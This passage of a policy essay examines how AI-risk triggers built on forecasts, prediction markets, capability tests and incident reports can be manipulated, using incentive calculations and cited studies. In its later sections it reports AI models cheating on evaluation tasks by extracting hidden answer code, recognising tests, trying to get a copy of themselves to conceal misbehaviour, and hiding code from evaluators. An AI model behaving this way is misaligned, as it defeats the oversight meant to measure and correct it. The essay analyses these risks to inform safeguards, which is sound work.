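The regulator can raise s, but not very far. For her to be tempted to misreport only when her belief is within five percentage points of the threshold, √(B/s) must equal 0.05, so s = 400 × B. If a pause would take $1 million off the value of her shares, s has to be $400 million. Narrowing the range to one point would take $10 billion. The regulator could recover the money by charging her a fixed fee in advance, without changing her incentives. But if the fee were the full $400 million, she would lose $324 million overall if she reported 10 percent and the event happened, and few forecasters could sign a contract with that risk.

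The same formula applies to someone who wants the trigger to fire, such as a competitor of the developer. If his belief is less than √(B/s) below the threshold, he gains by reporting the threshold. A regulator might notice a suspicious number of reports at 9.9 or 10 percent over many forecasts, but a trigger for rare catastrophes won't produce many forecasts to examine.

(The formula measures the temptation and doesn't predict what people will do. Many forecasters wouldn't lie for $1 million, and professional ones have a reputation to lose, at least on questions where somebody eventually learns the answer.)

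### A panel of twenty

Averaging many forecasts reduces each one's influence, but one forecaster can still keep a trigger from firing when the average is near the threshold. Suppose a trigger fires when the average of 20 forecasts reaches 10 percent, and the honest average is 10.4. The forecasts total 208 points, so someone must cut more than 8 points to bring the average below 10. A member who believes 12 percent can do that alone by reporting under 4 percent. If s is $10,000, this costs her about $64. If the other reports are secret, she can't tell how low to go and may report zero to be safe, but even that costs only $144.

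She can't do it without allies if the honest average is 12 percent. The total is then 240 points, and reporting zero removes only 12 of the 40 points she needs to remove, which leaves the average at 11.4. The table shows what a group would have to do if all 20 members believe 12 percent.

| Members who lie | Each must report just under | Cost to each | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | not possible | – | – |
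| 4 | 2% | $100 | $400 |
| 8 | 7% | $25 | $200 |
| 10 | 8% | $16 | $160 |
| 20 | 10% | $4 | $80 |

The total cost falls as the group grows, because the cost of a lie rises with the square of its size and each member of a larger group can tell a smaller one. A developer that would lose $4 billion from a pause could easily reimburse everyone. The panel is protected by the difficulty of recruiting several members without one of them telling the regulator, and this difficulty increases with the size of the group. But people with the same interest don't have to conspire. If ten of the 20 members own AI shares and each privately shades her estimate by a little over four points, the trigger doesn't fire.

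Using the median instead of the average would make the forecast harder to manipulate. If every member believes the probability is 12 percent, four can report zero without moving the median, and ten would have to do so to bring it below the threshold. The drawback is that an honest minority has just as little effect on the median, even if only that minority has understood a worrying test result.

### A market with an automated market maker

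A prediction market has a defence that a panel lacks: anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Small markets often use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. Under the economist Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule*, a trader who moves the price from p to r eventually receives b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. (A negative amount is a loss.) The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price.

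Suppose the price is 12 percent, a trader agrees with it, and she pushes it down to 9 anyway. Her expected loss is b times the *relative entropy*, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

> expected loss = b × [p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

For 12 and 9 percent, the bracket comes to 0.0345 − 0.0295 = 0.005. If b is $10,000, she expects to lose about $50, with an 88 percent chance of winning $335 and a 12 percent chance of losing $2,877.

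An investor with $50 million in chip shares that would fall 2 percent if a pause began would save $1 million by keeping the trigger from firing. The sponsor would have to set b at about $200 million to make this trade cost the investor $1 million on average. With b at that level, the sponsor could lose up to $139 million if the market opened at 50 percent.

So the price is safe only if other traders push it back. Anyone who still believes the probability is 12 percent can expect to earn the $50 that the manipulator loses by trading against the move. Once the price is back, the manipulator has to pay again to move it. Doing this every day for a year would cost about $18,000, still far less than $1 million.

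Sometimes nobody will push the price back. An expected profit of $50 may not be worth the trouble, especially if the trader has to tie up $335 until the contract ends and will probably lose it. Traders also run out of money or dislike the risk. And they may not recognise the move as manipulation. If the price of a contract on an AI catastrophe suddenly falls, the seller could be an investor protecting his shares or a laboratory employee who has just seen a reassuring test result. A sensible trader who can't tell which will move her own estimate part of the way towards the new price.

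### What happened when people tried to move prices

Early experiments suggested that markets could resist manipulation. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter had participants trade an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. Each had a private clue that ruled out one of the wrong values, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. In some sessions, half of the traders also earned a bonus for a higher price. They bid too much, but the others changed the prices at which they would trade, and the market ended up about as accurate as without the bonus. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who had to forecast the asset's value from its price alone. Some traders had a stake in the outsiders' forecasts and tried to mislead them, but there was no sign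 that the forecasts became less accurate.

Real election markets also recovered quickly. On 15 October 2004, a single trader on the betting site TradeSports drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, found that the effect was no longer statistically detectable three minutes after the selling stopped. A smaller attack a month earlier took about 45 minutes to wear off. Rhode and Strumpf also went through newspaper reports of election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and often accused each other of rigging the odds. Around the 19 alleged attacks they identified, prices typically returned to near their earlier level within days, although the effects seemed to last longer in local races. (Nobody can establish now which of the accusations were true.)

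One of the two researchers placed bets himself to be sure that they carried no information. During the 2000 presidential campaign, he made 11 bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic exchange, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which side to back. The bets totaled $3,116, about 2 percent of all trading in those markets. On average, half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve. When he bet in two related markets at once, as someone with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day.

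In October 2004 the trader put in about $20,000 and would have lost a little over 10 percent of it if he had bought his position back immediately. He could therefore have set off a trigger that fired the first time the price crossed a threshold for roughly $2,000. If the trigger had used the average price over a week, an attack that lasted minutes would have had almost no effect. Averaging would also remove an unfairness in the first rule, under which anyone who wants the trigger to fire needs to succeed only once, while anyone who wants to prevent it from firing has to hold the price down continuously.

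Averaging won't stop someone who is prepared to keep paying. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines nearly 300,000 transactions in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, another betting site. One trader placed more than a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney to win, and lost $6.9 million. For several hours on election day, his large standing orders absorbed other people's trades and kept Intrade's price almost still, while the odds on a rival exchange, Betfair, changed sharply. He withdrew the orders as the last swing state finished voting, and Intrade's price immediately moved to match Betfair's.

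His motive is unknown, and he may have expected Romney to win. Rothschild and Sethi thought it more plausible that he was trying to keep up donations, morale and turnout. A later version of their paper (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) described the manipulation as sustained and "modestly successful", though the market's forecasts were still accurate overall. For a developer that would lose $4 billion from a pause, $6.9 million would be less than 0.2 percent of the amount at stake.

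The largest experiment also had the longest-lasting effects. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to one of three groups. With a single trade in each market, they pushed the price up by five percentage points in one group and down by five in another. They left the third group alone. The gap between the first two groups started at 10 points and was 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

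At the time, Manifold's users traded in a currency that they could only give to charity, which might have made them less eager to correct a price. But Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 markets with real money, moving each price by four points for an average of $15.72. The gap again persisted for as long as they could follow it, about six days.

Market size explains some of the difference from the election studies. The average market in the main experiment had 27 traders. After a week, prices had gone 33 percent of the way back in markets with more traders than the median, and 17 percent in the others. They had gone 47 percent of the way back where Metaculus had an estimate for the same question and 23 percent elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. Such a difference would make sense, because an outside estimate gives traders something besides the price to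 go by. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their results understate the problem, because a real manipulator could trade more than once and vary the amounts. But a much larger push might have looked less credible and faded faster.

A market on AI catastrophe would probably resemble those on Manifold more than those on a presidential election. An analysis in Asterisk (2026) by the founder of FutureSearch found that the two largest real-money sites had only dozens of markets tracking AI, with $25 million in volume, mostly about which company would have the top model on some date. Weekly markets on Covid-19 cases that Kalshi, one of the two sites, opened in 2021 averaged $8,000 each. A question that a regulator needs answered every month for years may interest bettors just as little. More money doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the analysis found no significant relationship between volume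 and accuracy for markets that lasted less than 90 days.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make a price more accurate. In their model, other traders know that a manipulator is present but are uncertain what price he wants. They allow for his average bias, so it has no effect on the price. Informed traders can profit from his unpredictable trades, which gives people a reason to become informed. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson concludes that a real-money market open to almost anyone should become more accurate as more rich interests are known to want to move it.

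The argument depends on someone being able to find out the truth. In an election, a trader can commission a poll. The people who know what a laboratory's unreleased model can do are its employees, who may own shares in the company and whose employer may forbid them to trade. Outsiders could see that the developer has a reason to push the price down but have no way of learning what the price should be. The argument is therefore much stronger for markets on public facts than for most catastrophe triggers.

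An official also has to trust the price. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people playing managers made too little use of prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market. An opponent of a trigger may therefore not need to move the price if he can persuade a legislature that someone else has manipulated it.

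### When the forecast decides what happens next

So far the forecaster's stake has come from outside, but the payment for forecasting can also create one. Abaluck's forecasts state the risk *if development continues*, so nobody can score them if the trigger fires and development stops. Under the $10,000 payment rule, a forecaster who believes the risk is 12 percent expects about $8,940 if she reports just under the 10 percent threshold and development continues, but nothing if she reports 12 percent, because that stops development. Even a forecaster with no shares and no opinion about pauses therefore has a financial reason to keep the trigger from firing.

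A market has the same flaw if it refunds all bets when the trigger fires. Traders can profit by correcting the price from 9 percent to 9.9 percent, but not by correcting it to 12 percent, because that would fire the trigger and their bets would be refunded.

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, studied the general case, in which a decision-maker asks an expert how likely each possible action is to succeed and takes the one with the best forecast. The expert has no stake in which action is chosen, but only the forecast for that action can be scored. Othman and Sandholm proved that none of the usual symmetric scoring rules gives the expert the right incentives.

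A fixed fee largely solves this for a single threshold. The regulator could pay $9,100 whenever the trigger fires, which is what an honest forecaster who believes 10 percent would expect to earn if it did not fire. Someone who believes 12 percent then prefers the $9,100 fee to the $8,940 she could expect from reporting just under 10 percent, and someone who believes 8 percent prefers the $9,264 she expects from an honest report. However, every report above the threshold earns the same $9,100, so a forecaster has no reason to distinguish 12 percent from 50.

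*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives a more general solution, but it requires the decision-maker to keep some chance of taking every action, regardless of the forecasts. For example, when the trigger fires, the regulator might still let development continue one time in a hundred, chosen at random, and multiply the forecaster's payment by 100 on those occasions. The forecaster's expected pay then no longer depends on whether the trigger fires, so honest forecasting is again the best strategy. Randomizing is reasonable when choosing between two web page designs, but for AI the regulator would sometimes have to allow development that forecasters give a 12 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The regulator could allow it less often, but would then have to make larger payments each time.

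Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposed a *compensation rule* for experts who care about the decision. The rule pays the expert whatever the decision costs her, so that only the reward for accuracy influences her report. In the example, the regulator would add B to the $9,100. That is far cheaper than setting s at 400 × B, but the regulator has to know B.

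The regulator would have to know her stake quite precisely. If it underestimates the stake by only $1,000, she gains by keeping the trigger from firing whenever she believes the probability of danger is 22.5 percent or less. If it overestimates the stake by $1,000, she earns $10,100 when the trigger fires, so she would report a danger even if she believed there was none. Boutilier worked out limits on the damage such errors can do, which depend on how uncertain the decision-maker is about the stake. A regulator can at least check who owns shares, but it is harder to put a dollar value on the hope of a job at the laboratory or a lifelong conviction that AI should stop. Compensating the developer itself would mean paying it $4 billion to pause.

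Conditional forecasts can also mislead when everyone is honest, because of confounding, which *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, calls the "fatal flaw" of markets meant to guide decisions. Suppose there is an even chance that next month's tests go badly. The risk of catastrophe from continuing development is 20 percent if they do and 4 percent if they don't, so today it is 12 percent. The developer will stop on its own nine times out of ten if the tests go badly, and one time in ten if they don't. Development therefore continues mostly in the safer cases, and the chance of catastrophe *given that development continues* is 5.6 percent. That is the correct answer to the question as worded, but a 10 percent trigger based on it would not fire. The column suggests a second market to predict the first market's price just before the decision, when traders will already know most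 of what might influence the decision. This removes some of the confounding, but not the part due to facts that only the decision-maker knows.

If forecasters are asked for the unconditional probability of a catastrophe, and their warning leads to a pause that prevents it, a payment for accuracy penalises them for that warning.

### Keeping the facts from honest forecasters

Besides lying about a probability, as in the cases so far, a developer can control what the forecasters know. Suppose an honest panel puts the risk at 5 percent, and the developer has a test result that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the panel saw this result, it would raise its estimate to about 14 percent and the trigger would fire. If the developer withholds it, the estimate stays at 5 percent. No payment rule, median or market can correct the error, because every member has reported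 what she believes. The developer faces no penalty for inaccuracy because it made no forecast.

Forecasters can partly protect themselves by treating a developer's silence about a test as a bad sign. If they know the developer ran the test and would have published a good result, they can infer that the result was bad. But if there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test, they learn much less from silence. For example, if a dangerous model gives the alarming result 60 percent of the time and a safe one 20 percent, silence raises the panel's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 5 to about 6.6 percent. Requiring developers to register their tests in advance would therefore improve forecasts even if the results stayed confidential for a while.

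A company may withhold information without intending to manipulate a forecast, since it has ordinary commercial reasons to keep material like the redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic from competitors. The effect on an outside panel is the same either way.

An interested party can also tamper with the source that settles a forecast. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which was to be settled using maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the contract closed, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. The contract paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. *Mantic Monday* guesses that whoever was responsible made several hundred thousand dollars. If a trigger depends on a forecast of what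 a developer will *report*, the developer already controls the source and doesn't need to bribe anyone.

### Abaluck's remedies

The AI evaluators Abaluck proposes would have access to developers' internal records, which would make it harder for developers to withhold information. An AI evaluator owns no shares, although the company that made it may gain or lose from a competitor's pause. Abaluck would vary the evaluators' origins and hide from developers which ones are in use. Any detected communication between an evaluator and a model it is assessing would set off an immediate alert and a harsh response.

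Using several evaluators makes it harder for a model to collude with all of them, and keeping their identities secret makes it harder to write code or notes that would fool a particular one. But few companies make models good enough for this work, so a laboratory could probably guess most of the list. With so few evaluators, a single compromised one can also shift the average. If five evaluators would each give 12 percent, compromising one so that it reports zero lowers the average to 9.6 percent. The median would be much safer, because moving it would require compromising three.

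Different origins don't help if all the evaluators read the same incomplete record. They would all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Two of Abaluck's other suggestions add to this risk. He wants the evaluators to consider public prediction-market prices, so a price manipulation of the kind that cost Rasooly and Rozzi $15.72 could affect all of them at once. He also suggests markets inside the laboratories, where employees would be given money that they have to use for trading. Employees know things that outsiders don't, but many own shares that a pause would devalue, and they would be betting with someone else's money.

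Abaluck would have auditors check that the evaluators see everything. This is the most important of his safeguards, because the others depend on it. Some gaps should be fairly easy to find, such as when a company's chips were busy for 100 days but its records account for only 80. Auditors will find it harder to notice a conclusion that researchers reached in conversation and never wrote down, and a company that expects regular audits may encourage more such conversations.

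For wilful concealment he proposes large fines, loss of permission to train or deploy frontier models, and criminal liability. A fine deters only if it exceeds the gain from concealment divided by the chance of being caught. If concealment saves a developer $1 billion by avoiding a pause, and auditors discover one case in five, the fine has to be more than $5 billion. Criminal liability is probably the better deterrent, because an engineer who deletes a file gets none of that money but could go to prison, and so has a strong reason to refuse. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, and penalties for concealment wouldn't apply to a developer that avoids running a worrying experiment.

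None of this deters a model from hiding its own code from the evaluators. Abaluck concedes that probably no one can prevent this entirely. He would restrict models caught doing it and have evaluators account for the possibility in their forecasts. An evaluator that found nothing wrong would then have to add to its forecast for what a capable model might have hidden, with very little evidence about how much to add.

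## How test results and incident reports can be manipulated

A developer can influence whether a test sets off a trigger without reporting a false number. Somebody has to choose the test, decide how hard to try to bring out the model's ability, score the runs, and declare whether the score has passed the threshold, and the developer can influence all of these decisions. Test results still look harder to manipulate than probabilities, because an outsider who has the model can run the test again.

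### Which tests count

A trigger based on a test can't fire if nobody runs the test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, faults xAI for having no data on how well its models can do AI research, although automated research is one of Karnofsky's six tripwires. Companies seldom explain such gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 percent for justifying the risks they left out. Cohere did give a reason for excluding AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, saying that studies of those risks are methodologically immature. That may be right, but it won't change until someone does better studies.

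A developer can also run a test many times and report only the result it likes. The best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only one score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

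To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. It estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also said that any provider may test privately, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about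 language models, was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address companies' freedom to test dozens of versions and quietly drop all but the best.

Arena is right that the two copies differed only by chance, but a developer exploits chance when it picks the best of many scores. Arena's point about new votes is stronger, because luck affects a leaderboard score less as more votes come in. However, a safety test done once before release has no later data to correct a lucky result.

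A developer can make a trigger less likely to fire by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score, even if every score is genuine. Suppose a trigger fires when a model passes at least 50 percent of a set of tasks. If the model's true pass rate is 52 percent and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points, a single run has a 25 percent chance of scoring below 50. The lowest of five runs has a 77 percent chance, and the average of all five has about a 7 percent chance. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and the same rule would work for safety tests.

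Developers want high leaderboard scores because they help sell a model, but may want low scores on a safety test because a high one could delay its release. When a single test serves both purposes, these motives conflict. A developer that deliberately did badly on a well-known programming benchmark would lose customers, but few customers care how well a model advises on pathogens, so a low score there would lose it almost no business. Triggers are therefore harder to manipulate when they are based on abilities that developers like to advertise. A developer could still advertise a score from its model's best configuration and submit a simpler configuration for the safety test. Outsiders can notice this only if the developer discloses both configurations.

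### How hard the tester tries

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and a malicious user may try harder than the tester did. A model that solves a task on 20 percent of attempts falls well short of a 50 percent threshold if the tester allows one attempt. If the tester allows ten independent attempts, the model succeeds at least once 89 percent of the time. The fairer figure depends on the danger. Someone trying to break into a computer can make ten attempts and see at once which of them worked, but someone following laboratory instructions might need weeks to learn that one attempt had failed. A tester who wants a low score can therefore often give a respectable reason for choosing conditions that produce one.

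Deliberately weak testing is hard to tell apart from inexperience or lack of time. When Anthropic left step-by-step reasoning out of some early tests, an outsider looking only at the scores couldn't have told whether the omission was deliberate. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments on whether testers would try as hard as a realistic attacker. OpenAI's framework got 90 percent, Anthropic's and Microsoft's got 75 percent, and five companies got zero. A company could do better or worse in practice than it promised in writing.

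Some models can also lower their own test scores, or behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it observed "substantial situational awareness", including reasoning about the test environment, but didn't report how often this occurred. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

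METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, much of which was fairly overt. It would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to hide it. METR added that nobody can tell from ordinary pre-release tests whether a model is hiding such behaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's systems. A low score used for a trigger could therefore be wrong even if everyone involved is honest and a second tester gets the same result.

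### One set of runs, three scores

METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon with its usual software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

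| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four properly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the tester discards the cheating runs (four out of seven), and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The choice of how to score cheating had a much larger effect on METR's test because the test has so few long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

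GPT-5.6 Sol would not have set off a trigger at 16 hours, the dangerous level in the earlier example, under METR's standard method, but it would have under either of the others. The highest estimate is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by about a year and a half of AI progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out months earlier.

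There is a case for each of the three ways of scoring a run in which the model cheated. Such a run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly, which is a reason either to count it as a failure or to discard it. Discarding these runs, however, left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes badly overstates how well the model does software work. But if the trigger is meant to detect a model that can break into computer systems, finding a way around the test's restrictions may be evidence of that dangerous ability.

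METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgment may well be right, but it is based partly on the developer's data and an extrapolated trend, which makes it much closer to a forecast than an evidence trigger is supposed to be.

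Choosing the scoring rule before the test would stop anyone from picking the most convenient one afterwards. But if cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a developer that wants to avoid the trigger has less reason to train it not to cheat. METR also believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat, so a tester could influence the result even with the scoring rule fixed.

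### Vague thresholds and who applies them

A precise score is of little use if the threshold is vague. Stelling and colleagues scored whole frameworks without counting individual thresholds, but their results suggest that few thresholds are both quantified and tied to a test. Under the relevant criterion, a framework should have at least one measurable threshold for each type of risk, and it gets some credit even for naming a benchmark without a pass mark. Four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Magic) scored 25 percent, four scored 10 percent and four scored zero. A typical threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", so two honest judges could disagree about whether a model had crossed it in the same laboratory trial.

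Numerical thresholds don't necessarily prevent manipulation. xAI's framework set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. No test before release can count deaths, so someone still has to decide which test score corresponds to that much harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes a framework whose numerical thresholds were not tied to any particular threat or safeguard. In its 2026 index, the institute calls xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release.

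Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Once the thresholds were removed, Grok 4 no longer exceeded any, though the timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason.

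Google DeepMind made a subtler change to its framework. The second version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the third refers only to substantial acceleration over "historical rates". If the rate doubled in 2026 and then held steady, the 2028 rate would still be twice that of 2020–2024 but no higher than in the previous two years.

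Other thresholds depend on competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the model can fall below the threshold when another company releases an equally capable one. The argument for such clauses is that a fixed threshold puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on, while its extra caution does little for the public. But each company can use the others' conduct to justify lowering its own standards, and standards then fall across the industry.

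A revision is not always manipulation. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have learned that its original threshold was badly placed, or may have changed only the public document. They contrast the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic's version 3, which the company publicly explained at length. Published reasons let outsiders judge a change, but they don't stop a company from making it.

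Company leaders usually also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, they make all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove their power to override its internal safety advisers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. If a pause costs $4 billion, that is 4,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. Vague frameworks are also harder to violate, and Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation.

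Outside testers reduce this problem only if they can report what they find. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and METR had accepted the same condition for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR reports that the review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

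### Hidden and exaggerated incidents

A developer can most easily avoid reporting an incident by not discovering it. Suppose a trigger fires when a developer reports three serious incidents in a year. Two developers have five each, but one monitors its systems well and finds four, while the other finds one. The trigger fires only for the developer with better monitoring. METR praised OpenAI for the extensive monitoring that uncovered incidents and for sharing them, but a trigger based on a simple count would penalise developers for both.

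Reports from victims are a partial check on manipulation because developers don't control them. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own agents. But victims can usually show only that an incident occurred. Investigators often need the developer's records to establish that a particular model was involved.

A narrow definition can also keep a serious event from counting. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive was pressed about the company's possible role in an American military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A trigger that covers only autonomous AI would not fire in such a case, however many people died, but one that covers any use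 of AI in a fatal decision would fire much more often, including when the model contributed little.

A developer can gain time even when an event clearly qualifies. The European and Californian deadlines run only from discovery, so the developer has a reason to keep describing its findings as preliminary. Even a two-week delay is useful if the developer expects to release a model in ten days. However, a long delay, as in the Medicare case, does not prove concealment.

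People who want a trigger to fire have an incentive to make the evidence look worse. A competitor or a campaigner could provoke a model into alarming behaviour and present it as spontaneous, or describe a minor failure as a narrow escape. They are more likely to exaggerate than to stage real harm, which would usually be a serious crime. California's rule on deceptive models guards against some of this manipulation by excluding behaviour in tests designed to provoke it.

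Checking whether a report is exaggerated takes time, and the developer usually holds the records needed to do it. A regulator who waits three weeks for those records loses three weeks of warning. Acting before checking would reward false reports and make people slower to believe the next genuine one.

### The cost compared with shading a forecast

In the earlier example, a forecaster who believed that the risk was 12 percent could keep a 10 percent trigger from firing at an expected cost of about $4. She needed no accomplice and would be hard to expose. Even if the same kind of event happened repeatedly, an observer would need about 1,000 resolved forecasts to tell a true rate of 12 percent from one of 10 percent with reasonable confidence, and nobody will ever have that many for catastrophes.

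Falsifying test results is much riskier. Suppose a model passes 60 percent of 200 tasks and the developer reports 45 percent. If an outsider repeats the test, the result should again be near 60 percent, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 400 times. Everyone who saw the real results must also stay silent. If 20 people saw them and each independently has a 5 percent chance of speaking up, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

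But most of the methods described above don't involve falsifying anything, and they differ in how easily someone can expose them.

| Method | Who has to take part | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shading a forecast | One forecaster, if the estimate is close to the threshold | A long record of resolved forecasts |
| Falsifying a test result | Everyone who saw the real results | The original logs, or one independent repeat |
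| Reporting the lowest of several runs | Whoever selects the runs | A complete list of runs |
| Testing half-heartedly | Whoever plans the test | An outsider who tries harder |
| Choosing a scoring rule afterwards | Whoever analyses the results | Publication of the individual runs |
| Loosening a threshold | The company's leaders | A comparison of published versions, though this doesn't reverse the change |

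Evidence is much harder to manipulate than a forecast when an outsider can repeat the test and the threshold is precise, but it loses much of that advantage otherwise. When only the developer has the model, as with an unreleased one, outsiders need its permission to repeat a test. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Repeating a test may also take too long. Nobody can rerun an eight-week laboratory trial before a release planned for next month.

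Independent testers may have reasons to be lenient, for instance if the developer pays them and can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to keep companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also define four levels of assurance for audits. Only at the highest level can auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on information from the company.

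## Designs that combine forecasts with evidence

Forecasts tend to come earlier and test results are harder to fake, so it seems natural to use both. One simple rule is to fire the trigger only when both signals occur, and another is to fire it when either does.

### Both signals, or either one

As an invented example, suppose a forecast catches 80 percent of real dangers, gives a false alarm in 20 percent of the periods when no danger is coming, and provides nine months of lead time. A test catches 70 percent of dangers, gives a false alarm in 5 percent of those periods, and provides one month. If the two signals err independently, requiring both catches 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of dangers. Accepting either one misses a danger only when both signals miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94 percent.

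| Rule | Dangers caught | False alarms | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 80% | 20% | 9 months |
| Test alone | 70% | 5% | 1 month |
| Both required | 56% | 1% | 1 month |
| Either suffices | 94% | 24% | up to 9 months |

The "either" rule catches 94 dangers in 100. It gives nine months of warning for 80 of them and one month for the other 14, which only the test catches. If the safeguard takes six months to build, it will be ready in time for only the 80, the same number as with the forecast alone. The other 14 leave time only for measures that take effect within a month, such as withdrawing a model from sale. Requiring both the forecast and the test never leaves enough time to build the safeguard.

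False alarms are a bigger problem when the danger is rare. If danger is coming in 100 periods out of 1,000, the "both" rule fires correctly 56 times and falsely 9 times. The "either" rule fires correctly 94 times and falsely 216 times, so 70 percent of its firings are false. Moving from "both" to "either" catches 38 more dangers but adds 207 false alarms, or about five and a half for each extra danger caught. By the cost-loss rule, the change is worthwhile if the alarm only starts extra testing, but probably not if it shuts down an industry.

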